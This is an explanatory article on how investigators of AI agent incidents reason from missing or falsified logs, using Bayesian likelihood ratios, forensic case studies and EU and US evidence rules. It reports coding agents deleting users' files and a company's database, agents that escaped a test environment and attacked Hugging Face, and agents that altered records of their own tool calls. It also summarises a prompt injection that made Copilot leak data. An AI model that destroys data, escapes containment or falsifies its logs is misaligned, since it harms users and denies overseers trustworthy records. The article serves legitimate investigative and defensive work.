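# Inferring from missing records in AI incidents and audits

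## Records an AI agent leaves and the ways one can be missing

Inference from missing records means drawing a conclusion from the absence of a document or log entry that one had reason to expect. Auditors do it when an invoice has no matching receipt, and courts do it when a company cannot produce emails it had a duty to keep. People who investigate AI incidents now face the same problem, mostly because of agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. The software around the model, called a harness, passes it inputs, carries out its requests and usually writes the logs. A tool call is a request to run a command, read a file or contact a service. Agents make these calls quickly, and often with nobody watching, so an investigator depends on what the software recorded at the time.

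In October 2025, a developer named Mike Wolak lost every file he owned on a Linux system after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a recursive delete from the root of the file system. *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a review by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that Wolak sent Anthropic the conversation file, two debug logs and his command history. The debug logs contained thousands of permission-denied errors for system folders, as Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* also reports, but they recorded only the command's output, not the command itself. The missing command mattered because Wolak had left the permission checks on, and they had failed to detect how the shell would expand the command's shorthand into real file paths.

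Seven weeks later, another Claude Code user lost the home directory of a Mac. This time the log contained the command, which Willison (2025) reproduces: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The final `~/` stands for the home directory, so the command shows what went wrong, but nobody knows why the model added `~/`.

### One run, step by step

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what an agent writes to disk. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action, and compared successive images to find which files had changed. Suppose a user sends such an assistant a Telegram message asking it to tidy a project folder.

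OpenClaw first writes the message into a transcript, the ordered record of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. The entry holds the message's text and time, and usually the sender's Telegram name and ID. The transcript is stored in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. *Lab Notes* (2026), a forensic blog post, describes how Claude Code also keeps its session files under the home directory.

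Next the harness assembles the context, everything the model will read: standing instructions, notes from earlier conversations, and descriptions of the available tools. OpenClaw does not store this assembled text. An investigator can approximate it from the files it was built from, but those files change, and if the user edited one by hand, the transcript does not record the edit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in benchmark tests, where the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider each supply part of the input.

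The context then goes over the network to the provider, which may keep a copy. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), OpenAI's API keeps data for 30 days by default, and for zero days for customers with zero-retention terms. The provider sends back the model's answer, often with a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The provider decides how much of that trace to send. Gruber and Hilgert found that some models return the whole text, while the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries along with an encrypted block. OpenClaw saves whatever it receives, plus token counts and cost.

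When the model asks to run a command, two records should appear. The transcript gets an entry with the tool's name, its arguments and a unique ID, followed by a result under the same ID with the output, an error flag and a time. A runtime log in the system's temporary folder notes when the call started and ended. An investigator can match the two records by ID. Gruber and Hilgert treat a call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. Even small jobs produce many records. In the *Lab Notes* test, one simple request to Claude Code ran 97 commands.

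Tools also leave records outside the agent. *FALC* (2026), a model of the evidence AI systems leave over their life cycle, lists network artifacts and log entries among these records, which can show that a tool was available and that the agent used it. Many of them belong to other companies, so they can survive damage to the agent's own machine. Pignati's *The 9-Second Post-Mortem* recounts how a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups, and the founder rebuilt the business data from the payment processor's logs and email confirmations.

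Network records usually contain less detail. Gruber and Hilgert summarise earlier work on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together, in which investigators captured connections to OpenAI's servers but could see only encrypted content. The time of a connection can still be compared with other evidence. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, puts each session's creation time in the file name, to the millisecond, and *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) suggests matching that time against proxy logs. Similarly, a provider that charges by the token has to count tokens, so its usage records may show that a model ran during an hour with no transcript, though not what it did.

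Sometimes the outside record is the only one available. An October 2026 entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series on agent activity seen on the public internet, covers automated searches of historical newspapers by an unknown model and operator.

### What investigators need and the public seldom gets

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts with three kinds of causes that an investigator may have to tell apart. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or a fault in the harness (which the paper calls scaffolding). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly; the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

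They then ask what information would test each explanation, and arrive at three categories:

- Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of every component. They include prompts, outside material such as web pages, reasoning traces, actions, and metadata such as times and session identifiers. A filter that let a malicious email through has inputs and outputs of its own, and those belong in the log too.
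- System documentation and access covers the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature and random seed, and a log of changes. In serious cases it extends to access to the system itself, so that investigators can re-run the incident.
- Tool information covers which tools the agent had, in which versions, with what permissions, what errors they returned, and what state they were in before and after. The contents of a shopping cart would count.

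Reasoning traces, the model's outputs and log metadata are relevant to all three kinds of cause. Tool information mainly helps with context, but some of it is not available elsewhere. For example, browser snapshots from one session may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

EchoLeak was a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories describe the attack but omit the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log for Copilot's defences. Without these records, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, which would require a different repair.

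Public incident databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor are even less complete, because they draw on news articles, which almost never contain logs. Logs are often private or commercially sensitive, companies are unsure what liability they take on by sharing them, and organisations have no secure channel for exchanging them. Developers also have little incentive to publish findings that reflect badly on them. The sources behind news reports can also disappear. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that is no longer online. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents to regulators, but the regulators may not make those records public.

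Outside investigators got much better access to records after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test escaped their environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two reports released on the same day in August, a 37-page one by OpenAI and a 91-page independent one. For the independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, the evaluation group where two of them work, wants future investigators to also be able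 to run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### Six kinds of absence

An expected record is one that the system as configured would have produced, or that a rule would have required, if the event in question had happened. When an expected record is missing, or an investigator only assumed there would be one, the gap can have six causes.

Some records *never existed*, such as the command in Wolak's case and OpenClaw's assembled context. AutoGen is a more complicated example. Researchers recovered no structured logs of its tool calls, partly because its developers had deprecated runtime logging. But Gruber and Hilgert point out that those researchers had not treated reasoning traces or structured action records as categories of evidence to look for, so their result is weaker than a finding that the software writes no such logs.

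Other records existed, but *nobody kept them*. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so restarting it after an incident can destroy the log an investigator wants. By default, its register of subagents, the helper agents that take on part of a job, also drops each entry about an hour after creating it. How long a provider keeps records can depend on what it detected. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Analysts also discard records. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, filter out empty and incomplete runs before studying the rest. This is sensible when measuring a model's average skill, but risky when investigating an incident, because the run that crashed may be the one investigators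 need.

A *fault* can destroy a record without anyone intending it. In the Hugging Face investigation, most transcripts appeared to lack a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran, were reset. An unknown share of transcripts seemed to stop early. The fault can also be the agent's own mistake. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted a user's home directory by "an honest mistake." Such a deletion could also erase the agent's transcripts if they were stored in that directory.

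People also delete records on purpose, for good reasons and bad. If a user deletes an OpenClaw session, the program removes it from the index and renames the file with a deletion time, so a search of the index finds nothing even though the transcript is still on the disk. LM Studio keeps its session files until someone deletes them by hand, so a missing one is more suspicious than an OpenClaw log missing after two days, which the software removes automatically. *Lab Notes* recommends an alert for any deletion or bulk change in an agent's log folders, on the grounds that such events are rare and usually worth checking.

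A record can exist but be *withheld or redacted*. Some reasoning traces reach the customer only as summaries, and Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI removed some context from the passage on how the main Hugging Face model was trained and used. Because someone still has the information, an investigator can ask for it and take any refusal into account.

Finally, a *false entry* can replace the true one. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had altered what the record of some tool calls showed. This kind of missing record is the hardest to notice because an entry with the right format is in the right place, and only a comparison with another record will expose it.

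### Gaps and silent records

The form of an absence matters as well as its origin. A gap is a stretch of time or sequence with no entries in a log or transcript, even though the system was running. Container resets left gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts by removing pieces of them. A silent record is intact and has entries from before and after the event in question, but none for the event itself.

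In March 2025, a user of the coding editor Cursor reported in the forum thread *Cursor deleted all files in directory* that a project's files had disappeared during a session in which the agent could run commands without approval. The chat was still readable but contained nothing about deletion. The agent may have deleted the files by a route the chat does not display, or something else on the machine may have deleted them. The thread closed without establishing the cause.

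A gap in a log leaves every event in that period undocumented, so by itself it is rarely evidence of any particular one. If a log covers the period but doesn't mention an event, that can be much stronger evidence that the event did not happen, but only if the log would have captured it. Wolak's debug logs did not mention the command, although one had certainly run. *Claude Code ate my repo*, by spikelab, describes another case, in which a commit deleted 876 files during a Claude Code session about something else. Nobody in that session had mentioned deletion or run the usual command for it. Ten sessions were active on the same repository and shared one staging area, the list of changes that git will include in the next commit. One session's transcript could therefore be complete and still not explain what that session committed.

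### Two questions about a missing record

When a record is missing, people usually want to know what happened. They may also want to know who should bear the consequences if nobody can find out. These two questions are easy to confuse, but they need different kinds of answer.

How strongly a missing record supports one hypothesis about what happened over another depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the absence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Who bears the consequences of the missing record is a question of duty and fairness. Courts address it as a question of spoliation, meaning the destruction, alteration or loss of evidence that someone had a duty to preserve.

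Suppose an operator restarts OpenClaw two days after an incident, and the restart clears the runtime log. The missing log is almost no evidence about what the agent did, because the restart would have cleared it however the agent had behaved. A customer who lost data might still argue that the operator should have copied the log first and should pay for damage that nobody can now trace. Or suppose an employee deletes a transcript to hide an error, but an outside service's logs survive and show every action the agent took. Those logs leave little to infer about the agent, but the employee still has to answer for the deletion.

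## How much a missing record should change a belief

Suppose a customer's database has disappeared, and an investigator suspects that an agent ran the command that deleted it. The agent's log has no entry for such a command. The investigator can use Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, to calculate how much the missing entry should change the belief they held before opening the log.

Write H for the hypothesis that the agent ran the command, N for the hypothesis that it did not, and A for the absence of an entry. The vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule then gives the probability of H once the investigator has seen A:

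P(H | A) = P(H) × P(A | H) / P(A)

The same equation for N also has P(A) at the bottom, so dividing the first equation by the second removes it:

P(H | A) / P(N | A) = [P(H) / P(N)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | N)]

The left side is the odds on H after seeing the log. The first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the last bracket is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

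An investigator either finds a record or doesn't, so the chance of an absence is 1 minus the chance of finding the record:

likelihood ratio for an absence = (1 − chance of finding the record if H) / (1 − chance of finding it if N)

Anyone who would count an entry as evidence for the command must therefore count a missing entry as evidence against it. *Digital evidence, ‘absence’ of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning* (Biedermann and Vuille, 2016) makes this point about phone signals. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. If a log records only one call in ten but never contains a false entry, an entry proves the call happened, while a missing entry multiplies the odds that it happened by 0.9.

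### Created, kept and found

An investigator finds a record only if the software created it, it survived until someone looked, and the search turned it up. The chance of finding it is the product of the chances of these three steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The investigator has to estimate all three chances under each hypothesis, because any of them may differ between hypotheses.

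A record can be missing because it was never created, did not survive or was not found, and the chance of survival often differs most between competing accounts. Suppose an agent made a payment, and the dispute is whether the operator ordered it or the agent acted unprompted. In this invented example, the harness creates a record 95% of the time and a search finds a surviving record 90% of the time, whichever account is true. But an operator who gave an improper order has a reason to delete the transcript, so the chance of survival is 60% if the operator ordered the payment and 99% if the agent acted unprompted. The chance of finding no record is then about 49% in the first case and 15% in the second, so the missing transcript should multiply the odds that the operator ordered the payment by about 3.

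In *Follow the trace*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Vink (2025) models digital traces in a similar way, but uses a single probability that a trace is created and survives. In the thesis's fictional case, police find 450 illegal documents on a man's computer, and he says an intruder with remote access must have downloaded them. A remote access program called LogMeIn is installed, but it has no logs of use on the day of the download. Vink estimates a 98% chance that such an intruder would have used LogMeIn, and a 98% chance that search-history traces on the computer would be created and survive. If the second figure also applied to LogMeIn's logs, they would be missing only about 4% of the time under the man's account. Under the prosecution's account, they would be missing 90% to 98% of the time rather than always, because somebody else might have been connected for another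 reason. The missing logs alone would therefore favour the prosecution's account by between 23 and 25 to 1.

The third factor, the search, is the one investigators control. Someone who looks for a deleted OpenClaw transcript only in the session index, and not on the disk, should assume they had a low chance of finding it and so give its absence little weight.

### A silent record

Suppose a log captures 95% of an agent's tool calls and never lists a call the agent did not make. The chance of finding no entry for a disputed call is then 5% if the agent made the call and 100% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.05, so the missing entry divides the odds that the agent made the call by 20.

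How probable a call remains after its record is found missing depends on the other evidence. Suppose the missing record divides the odds that the agent made the call by 20. An investigator who started at even odds would end at 1 to 20, a probability just under 5%. If a cloud provider's records and a witness had already made the call 99% probable, the odds would fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, so the investigator should still think it 83% probable that the agent made the call and the log missed it.

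A missing record is much weaker evidence when the search is poor. If the analyst's search would find only 80% of the entries that exist, the overall chance of finding the record falls from 95% to 76%, and not finding it divides the odds by about 4 instead of 20.

The 95% capture rate also has to apply to the kind of call in dispute. A log could average 95% while capturing every ordinary call and missing every command run by a script that the agent wrote. Mike Wolak's debug logs recorded only output, so they could not have contained the command that deleted his files. Its absence from them therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence either way.

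An investigator can also mistakenly count the same absence many times. Suppose the deletion would have taken ten calls, and the log has none of them. Multiplying ten factors of 20 gives odds of about ten trillion to one against the deletion, but this is valid only if the log misses each call independently. If the 5% of calls missing from the log all come from sessions in which logging was off throughout, the chance of losing all ten is still 5%, and ten missing entries are no stronger evidence than one. Logging faults often affect whole sessions, so it is safer to assume this until somebody has checked.

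### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A missing record is evidence against an event if the event would have made the record more likely and the search would probably have found it. It doesn't prove that the event didn't happen, but people often dismiss a negative finding entirely by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* (Thompson and Scurich, 2018) warns that this saying can mislead in forensic science, where a negative finding means that somebody looked for a trace and failed to find it. According to a study of jurors quoted by Temple Law School, failing to find something is evidence of its absence as long as a search is more likely to detect a real trace than to report one that isn't there.

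The saying holds when the likelihood ratio is close to 1, which can happen because the event seldom leaves the trace. Tuzet's *On the Absence of Evidence* describes the case of Robert Fuesting, who was charged with drug offences after the US government found a large marijuana field on his property. Fuesting wanted his banker and attorney to testify that his accounts and tax returns showed no large sums. The judge excluded the testimony because the absence of large sums had too many other plausible explanations, such as a drug dealer keeping cash at home.

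The saying also holds when nobody has looked. Tuzet distinguishes knowing that there are no footprints in the snow from not knowing whether there are any. Forensic writers call the result of a search that found nothing "negative evidence", and a silent record is evidence of this kind. A gap is what they call "missing evidence", which includes tests that the police never ran.

An absence can also be worthless as evidence because of the hypotheses being compared. In *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?’*, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019) work through four versions of an assault case in which one person spits on another and a laboratory tests a T-shirt for DNA.

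In the first version, the prosecution says that the victim spat several times on her attacker. The suspect says he never met her. Police arrested him 20 minutes later in the same T-shirt, and the laboratory finds only his own DNA on it. If the prosecution is right, the victim's DNA must have failed to transfer or the laboratory must have failed to recover it, which has probability t₀. If the suspect is right, there was none of her DNA to find. The chance that the shirt carried no stray DNA from anyone else is the same in both accounts and cancels out, so the likelihood ratio is t₀. Because t₀ is below 1, the absence of her DNA supports the suspect. If he had changed his shirt straight after the alleged attack, the same finding would support neither account.

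In the second version, everyone agrees that the attacker spat on the victim, but the suspect says the attacker was somebody else. The laboratory finds only the victim's own DNA on her shirt. Either the attacker's DNA failed to transfer or the laboratory missed it, and the chance of that is about the same whether the attacker was the suspect or another man, so the ratio is about 1.

The other two versions involve a stranger's DNA. If it is on the suspect's shirt, the ratio stays at t₀, because the victim's DNA is still missing and the stranger's could have been there anyway. If it is on the victim's shirt, it supports the suspect's innocence, because it may have come from the real attacker.

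The second version matches a common problem with agents. In the case spikelab described, several sessions shared one repository. Suppose an investigator wants to know which of two sessions staged the deletions, and neither transcript mentions them. If both sessions were equally likely to leave out such a step, its absence from both transcripts doesn't help the investigator choose between them. If the question were whether an agent or a disk fault had removed the files, the same absence would be evidence against an agent having done it, to the extent that the agents' transcripts normally include such steps.

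### A phone that sent no signal

The analysis by Biedermann and Vuille concerns a case before the Swiss Federal Criminal Court. Someone had thrown a hand grenade at a woman at 6:30 one morning, injuring her. Prosecutors suspected her estranged husband, whose DNA profile matched DNA on the grenade's lever. He said he had been in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but investigators established that he had crossed from Switzerland into Italy about five hours after the attack. The police examined data from his mobile devices and found no signal from them at the scene at the time of the attack.

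The man appealed against an extension of his pretrial detention. The court wrote that the missing signal did not necessarily rule out that he had been there. This was true, but the court considered only the prosecution's side. It treated the lack of a signal as consistent with his guilt, though a signal would have been consistent with his guilt too. Biedermann and Vuille point out that experts do the same with gunshot residue. They call particles on a suspect's hands consistent with firing a gun, and when they find none, they note that the suspect may have washed or worn gloves.

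To estimate what the missing signal was worth, Biedermann and Vuille broke the reasoning into a chain and assigned example probabilities to each link:

| Link in the chain | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| He was the attacker → he was at the scene | 1 | 0.001 |
| He was at the scene → his devices were there | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| His devices were there → the police detect a signal | 0.9 | 0.0001 |

If he was the attacker, the chance of a signal is about 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%, so the chance of no signal is about 10.9%. If he was not, the chance of no signal is about 99.8%, which is 9.16 times as high. On these numbers, the missing signal should have cut the odds of his guilt to about a ninth of what they were, though it didn't clear him.

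A man planning a murder might leave his phone at home or switch it off. We can include this in the model by lowering the chance that his devices were at the scene and detectable. If that chance were only 50%, with the other numbers unchanged, the ratio would fall from 9 to about 2. If an attacker's phone were no more likely to give a signal than an innocent man's, the ratio would be 1, and the missing signal would not help the defence. Planning alone can't make the missing signal evidence for the prosecution, because that would require the attacker's phone to be less likely to appear at the scene than the phone of a man who was nowhere near it.

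At that stage, the court only had to decide whether there was strong suspicion and a risk such as flight or reoffending, and Biedermann and Vuille don't dispute its decision. They worry that a trial court might reason in the same one-sided way. People investigating AI incidents can make the same mistake by treating a logged call as proof of what an agent did and a missing one as a sign that the agent hid what it did.

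### How jurors weigh a negative result

*Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* (Thompson, Scurich and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ordinary people adjust for the chance of detection. Mock jurors considered a defendant who was accused of firing a gun but had tested negative for gunshot residue. The researchers varied the probability that the test would detect residue on someone who had fired a gun.

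In the first experiment, with 115 undergraduates, that probability was 0%, 50% or 100%. The students were less likely to convict at 100% than at 0%, as they should have been. But their verdicts at 50% did not differ significantly from those at 0%, so they seem to have given the negative result little or no weight. Expert testimony made no significant difference, whether the expert stressed that the result was useful for drawing inferences or said that it was deductively inconclusive.

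The second experiment used 420 people from a jury pool and five probabilities of detection: 0%, 50%, 60%, 90% and 100%. These jurors were more likely to convict at 0% or 50% than at 100%, but verdicts didn't differ between the middle groups. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people weigh missing evidence on a crude three-step scale: no weight if detection was impossible, a great deal if it was certain, and a moderate amount for everything in between.

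Under Bayes' rule, the middle groups should reach very different conclusions. Assuming no false positives, a negative result divides the odds of guilt by 2 when the test detects 50% of shooters, by 2.5 at 60%, and by 10 at 90%. A juror who treats 60% and 90% alike misses a fourfold difference in the odds. This matters for agent logs because most of them capture some events but not all.

The students' result at 50% calls for some caution. Failing to find a difference is itself a negative finding, so its weight depends on how likely the experiment was to detect one. The 115 students were divided among three probabilities, with fewer than 40 per group on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

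### A gap with unknown contents

An investigator who finds a gap knows that evidence is missing but not what it would have shown. One response is to ignore the gap. *Gaps in the Evidence* (Di Bello and Urbaniak, 2023) quotes Hamer's 2012 argument that missing evidence might have pointed either way, so the two possibilities cancel out.

Their counterexample is based on an American lawsuit against the retailer Target. A customer who slipped and was injured in a store said the floor was slippery. Target had kept only part of the surveillance video. Nobody can say what the deleted part showed, but a store has more reason to delete a video of a slippery floor than one of a dry floor. The deletion therefore makes a slippery floor more probable. Hamer's argument is right only if Target was equally likely to delete the video whether the floor was slippery or dry.

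It may be impossible to learn what a missing record contained, but the fact that it is missing is still evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. In an invented example, an operator runs many agent sessions, and misconduct occurs in 1 in 1,000 of them. Random faults leave a gap in the log of 2% of sessions. In 30% of the sessions with misconduct, the person or agent responsible deletes part of the log.

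A session with misconduct has a 31.4% chance of having a gap, 30% from deletion and 1.4% from a random fault when nothing was deleted (2% of the remaining 70%). An honest session has a 2% chance. Dividing 31.4% by 2% gives a likelihood ratio of about 16, which seems like strong evidence of misconduct.

Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 involve misconduct, and about 31 of those have a gap in their records. Of the other 99,900, about 1,998 also have a gap. An investigator who picks a session with a gap at random therefore has about a 1.5% chance (31 in 2,029) of finding misconduct. That is about 15 times the 0.1% rate across all sessions, but misconduct is so rare that nearly all sessions with gaps involve none. People go wrong here by confusing the chance of a gap given misconduct, 31%, with the chance of misconduct given a gap, 1.5%.

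The location of a gap can matter more than its existence. Suppose the log is missing exactly the few minutes in dispute, and random faults cause this in only 0.1% of sessions. If anyone who deletes records deletes exactly those minutes, the likelihood ratio rises to about 300 and the probability of misconduct to about 23%. If only half of deliberate deletions remove exactly those minutes, the probability is about 13%.

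This stronger result depends on choosing the disputed minutes before looking at the gap. Almost any gap will seem suspiciously placed to someone who looks at it first and then searches for a nearby event it could be hiding. Biedermann and Vuille recommend a safeguard called pre-assessment, in which the examiner lists the possible findings, and how strong each would be as evidence, before any analysis.

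Other evidence also changes the starting point. The rate of one in 1,000 applies to a session chosen at random. If a customer's complaint and an outside service's records had already made misconduct 10% probable, the ordinary gap would raise that to about 64%, and the exactly matching gap to about 97%. If a gap raises suspicion, a complete log has to lower it. In this example, a complete log multiplies the odds of misconduct by 0.7.

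### Believing a claim and treating it as true

A court might reasonably rule against an operator over a gap in the records even if the chance of misconduct is only 1.5%. Tuzet explains how by distinguishing three conclusions people draw from a lack of evidence. The first is that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it, which is a fallacy. The second is only that the claim is plausibly true or false, which can be sound if a thorough search would have turned up evidence. The third, which courts often draw, is that they should *treat* the claim as true or false because one side had the burden of proof and didn't meet it.

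The presumption of innocence works in this third way. A court that acquits for lack of evidence treats the defendant as innocent, though it may privately think otherwise. In American employment law, the *McDonnell Douglas* rule can favour the person making the accusation. A job applicant can establish an initial case of discrimination by showing little more than that they were qualified and the employer chose someone of another race. If the employer then offers no evidence of another reason, the applicant wins. Tuzet accepts that the rule has some basis in probability, since an employer with an honest reason could usually state it easily. But the rule about who must produce evidence is what justifies the result, and a different rule could reverse it on the same facts.

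Di Bello and Urbaniak describe a murder case in which a man confessed to stabbing an elderly woman while trying to steal her money. Because he had confessed, the police never checked the tin box that held the money for fingerprints. The defence later argued that he was protecting others, and he had two sons with criminal records. The police skipped the test because of the confession, not because of anything they knew about the box, so its absence is not evidence that the prints would have cleared him. The likelihood ratio of the missing test is about 1, which means it should barely change the probability that he was guilty. A court could still decide for the defendant as a matter of policy, because the police were negligent.

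Di Bello and Urbaniak also question whether recovering a missing item always helps. If a forensic match is right 99% of the time and a witness is right 51% of the time, a court that convicts only when both point to guilt will convict about half of guilty defendants, compared with 99% on the match alone. The share of innocent defendants it acquits rises only from 99% to about 99.5%. They therefore suggest disregarding missing evidence unless there is reason to think it would have made the decision more reliable. By that test, the Target video matters a great deal, while an unreliable witness who never testified matters very little.

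An AI investigator should report conclusions about what probably happened separately from penalties for losing records. If a report says "the operator failed to keep the log, so we find that the agent sent the data", readers can't tell whether the investigator thinks the agent probably sent the data or is penalizing the operator for losing the log.

### Where the numbers come from

All of these calculations need probabilities, and investigators rarely have measured ones. The best evidence for this objection is Schramp and Gruber's (2026) review of thirteen works that use data to calculate likelihood ratios for digital traces. The works cover sensor measurements, movement patterns, and the matching of event streams, but none covers log data, the kind of trace that matters most in an agent investigation. Only two seriously consider which population the comparison data should come from. Six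 report only how well the method separates the two hypotheses, and nobody has validated any of the thirteen in real casework conditions.

The field is also young. In the conference poster *Evaluative Assessment of Digital Evidence*, Gruber found likelihood ratios only in niches such as identifying a camera from the noise in its images. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) is an attempt to go further by calculating ratios for a person's activity, which the phone doesn't record directly. Examiners elsewhere mostly reason in their heads and report categorical conclusions, according to *Evaluating digital forensic findings in Trojan horse defense cases using Bayesian networks* (2025), the journal version of Vink's chapter.

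Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, defend the method by treating a probability as a person's degree of belief given what that person knows, which doesn't have to be a frequency. A judge who puts a hypothesis at 10% considers it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. Even with a good statistic, someone has to judge whether it applies to the case. If locals commit 80% of the burglaries in a district, that figure may be of little use in judging a suspect arrested at the railway station. Bozza and colleagues would have experts supply the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, with both open to challenge.

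Biedermann and Vuille add that exact numbers are often unnecessary. To know which side an absence favours, an investigator only needs to judge which hypothesis makes it more probable. They argue that anyone who can't make that comparison shouldn't use the evidence. Vink makes a similar point about examiners, who already estimate these probabilities without writing them down.

These replies justify stating a probability that isn't based on an observed frequency, but they don't make it accurate. An expert who believes that a log captures 95% of calls, when it actually captures 60%, will divide the odds by 20 instead of 2.5. The lack of validation that Schramp and Gruber found is therefore a serious problem even if the probabilities are subjective.

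The usual remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different inputs. In Vink's fictional case, the five findings together favour the prosecution by 1,428 to 1 according to the text, although a figure caption gives 1,190. Assuming that the computer was well protected, or badly protected, moves the first number only to 1,477 or 1,363. The conclusion hardly depends on that assumption. Here is the same exercise for the invented gap example, with misconduct still in 1 session out of 1,000:

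| Chance of deletion after misconduct | Random gaps in 2% of sessions | In 0.5% | In 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 23% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 11% | 38% |

Each cell gives the probability of misconduct after finding a gap. Both inputs matter, but the rate at which wrongdoers delete logs is much harder to estimate than the rate of random loss, because wrongdoers who hide their misconduct successfully may never appear in the data. An operator can measure random loss by running the same harness on thousands of harmless tasks and counting the logs with gaps, whereas a court can't repeat an event such as a grenade attack. With known tool calls, the same test also gives the capture rate needed to interpret a silent record.

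A measured loss rate also limits how strong the inference can be. If random gaps occur in 2% of sessions, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 50 (100% divided by 2%), even if every wrongdoer deletes the log. A missing log could therefore raise a 1 in 1,000 probability of misconduct to just under 5% at most.

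## Which records to expect, and ordinary reasons they are absent

To check whether they should have expected a record, investigators can ask whether a rule required it, whether somebody had configured the system to write and keep it, and whether the system writes it in practice. The answers often differ. For example, a company may be legally required to keep a log that nobody switched on, or the log may be on but omit the kind of action in dispute.

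### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, or parts of products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts. The main duty, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, is that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and supervise it in use.

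Article 12 lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the Article doesn't mention tool calls. A hiring agent might comply by logging each applicant it rejected but not every file it opened, and a missing entry for one file would then mean little.

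Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the duty for providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market. Providers must keep the logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. If a rejected job applicant complains after eight months, the provider and the deployer may both have deleted the logs lawfully.

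None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

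An investigator in December 2026 therefore can't assume that a log existed because the AI Act required one. Other laws or a contract may still require one, and a lawsuit can create a separate duty to preserve evidence. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data the office needs to check compliance. Data covered by such an order become expected records.

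American evidence law has a rule for cases where the log exists and one side wants to use a missing entry as proof. Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement from outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7) makes an exception for evidence that a regularly kept record has no entry for something. The official text from govinfo (2011), together with a later amendment, sets these conditions:

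- The record must qualify as a business record. Someone with knowledge must have made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time, and making such records must have been the organisation's regular practice.
- The party must offer the missing entry to prove that the matter did not occur or exist.
- The organisation must have regularly kept records of matters of that kind.
- The circumstances must not suggest that the record is untrustworthy. Since 2014, the side opposing the evidence has had to show this.

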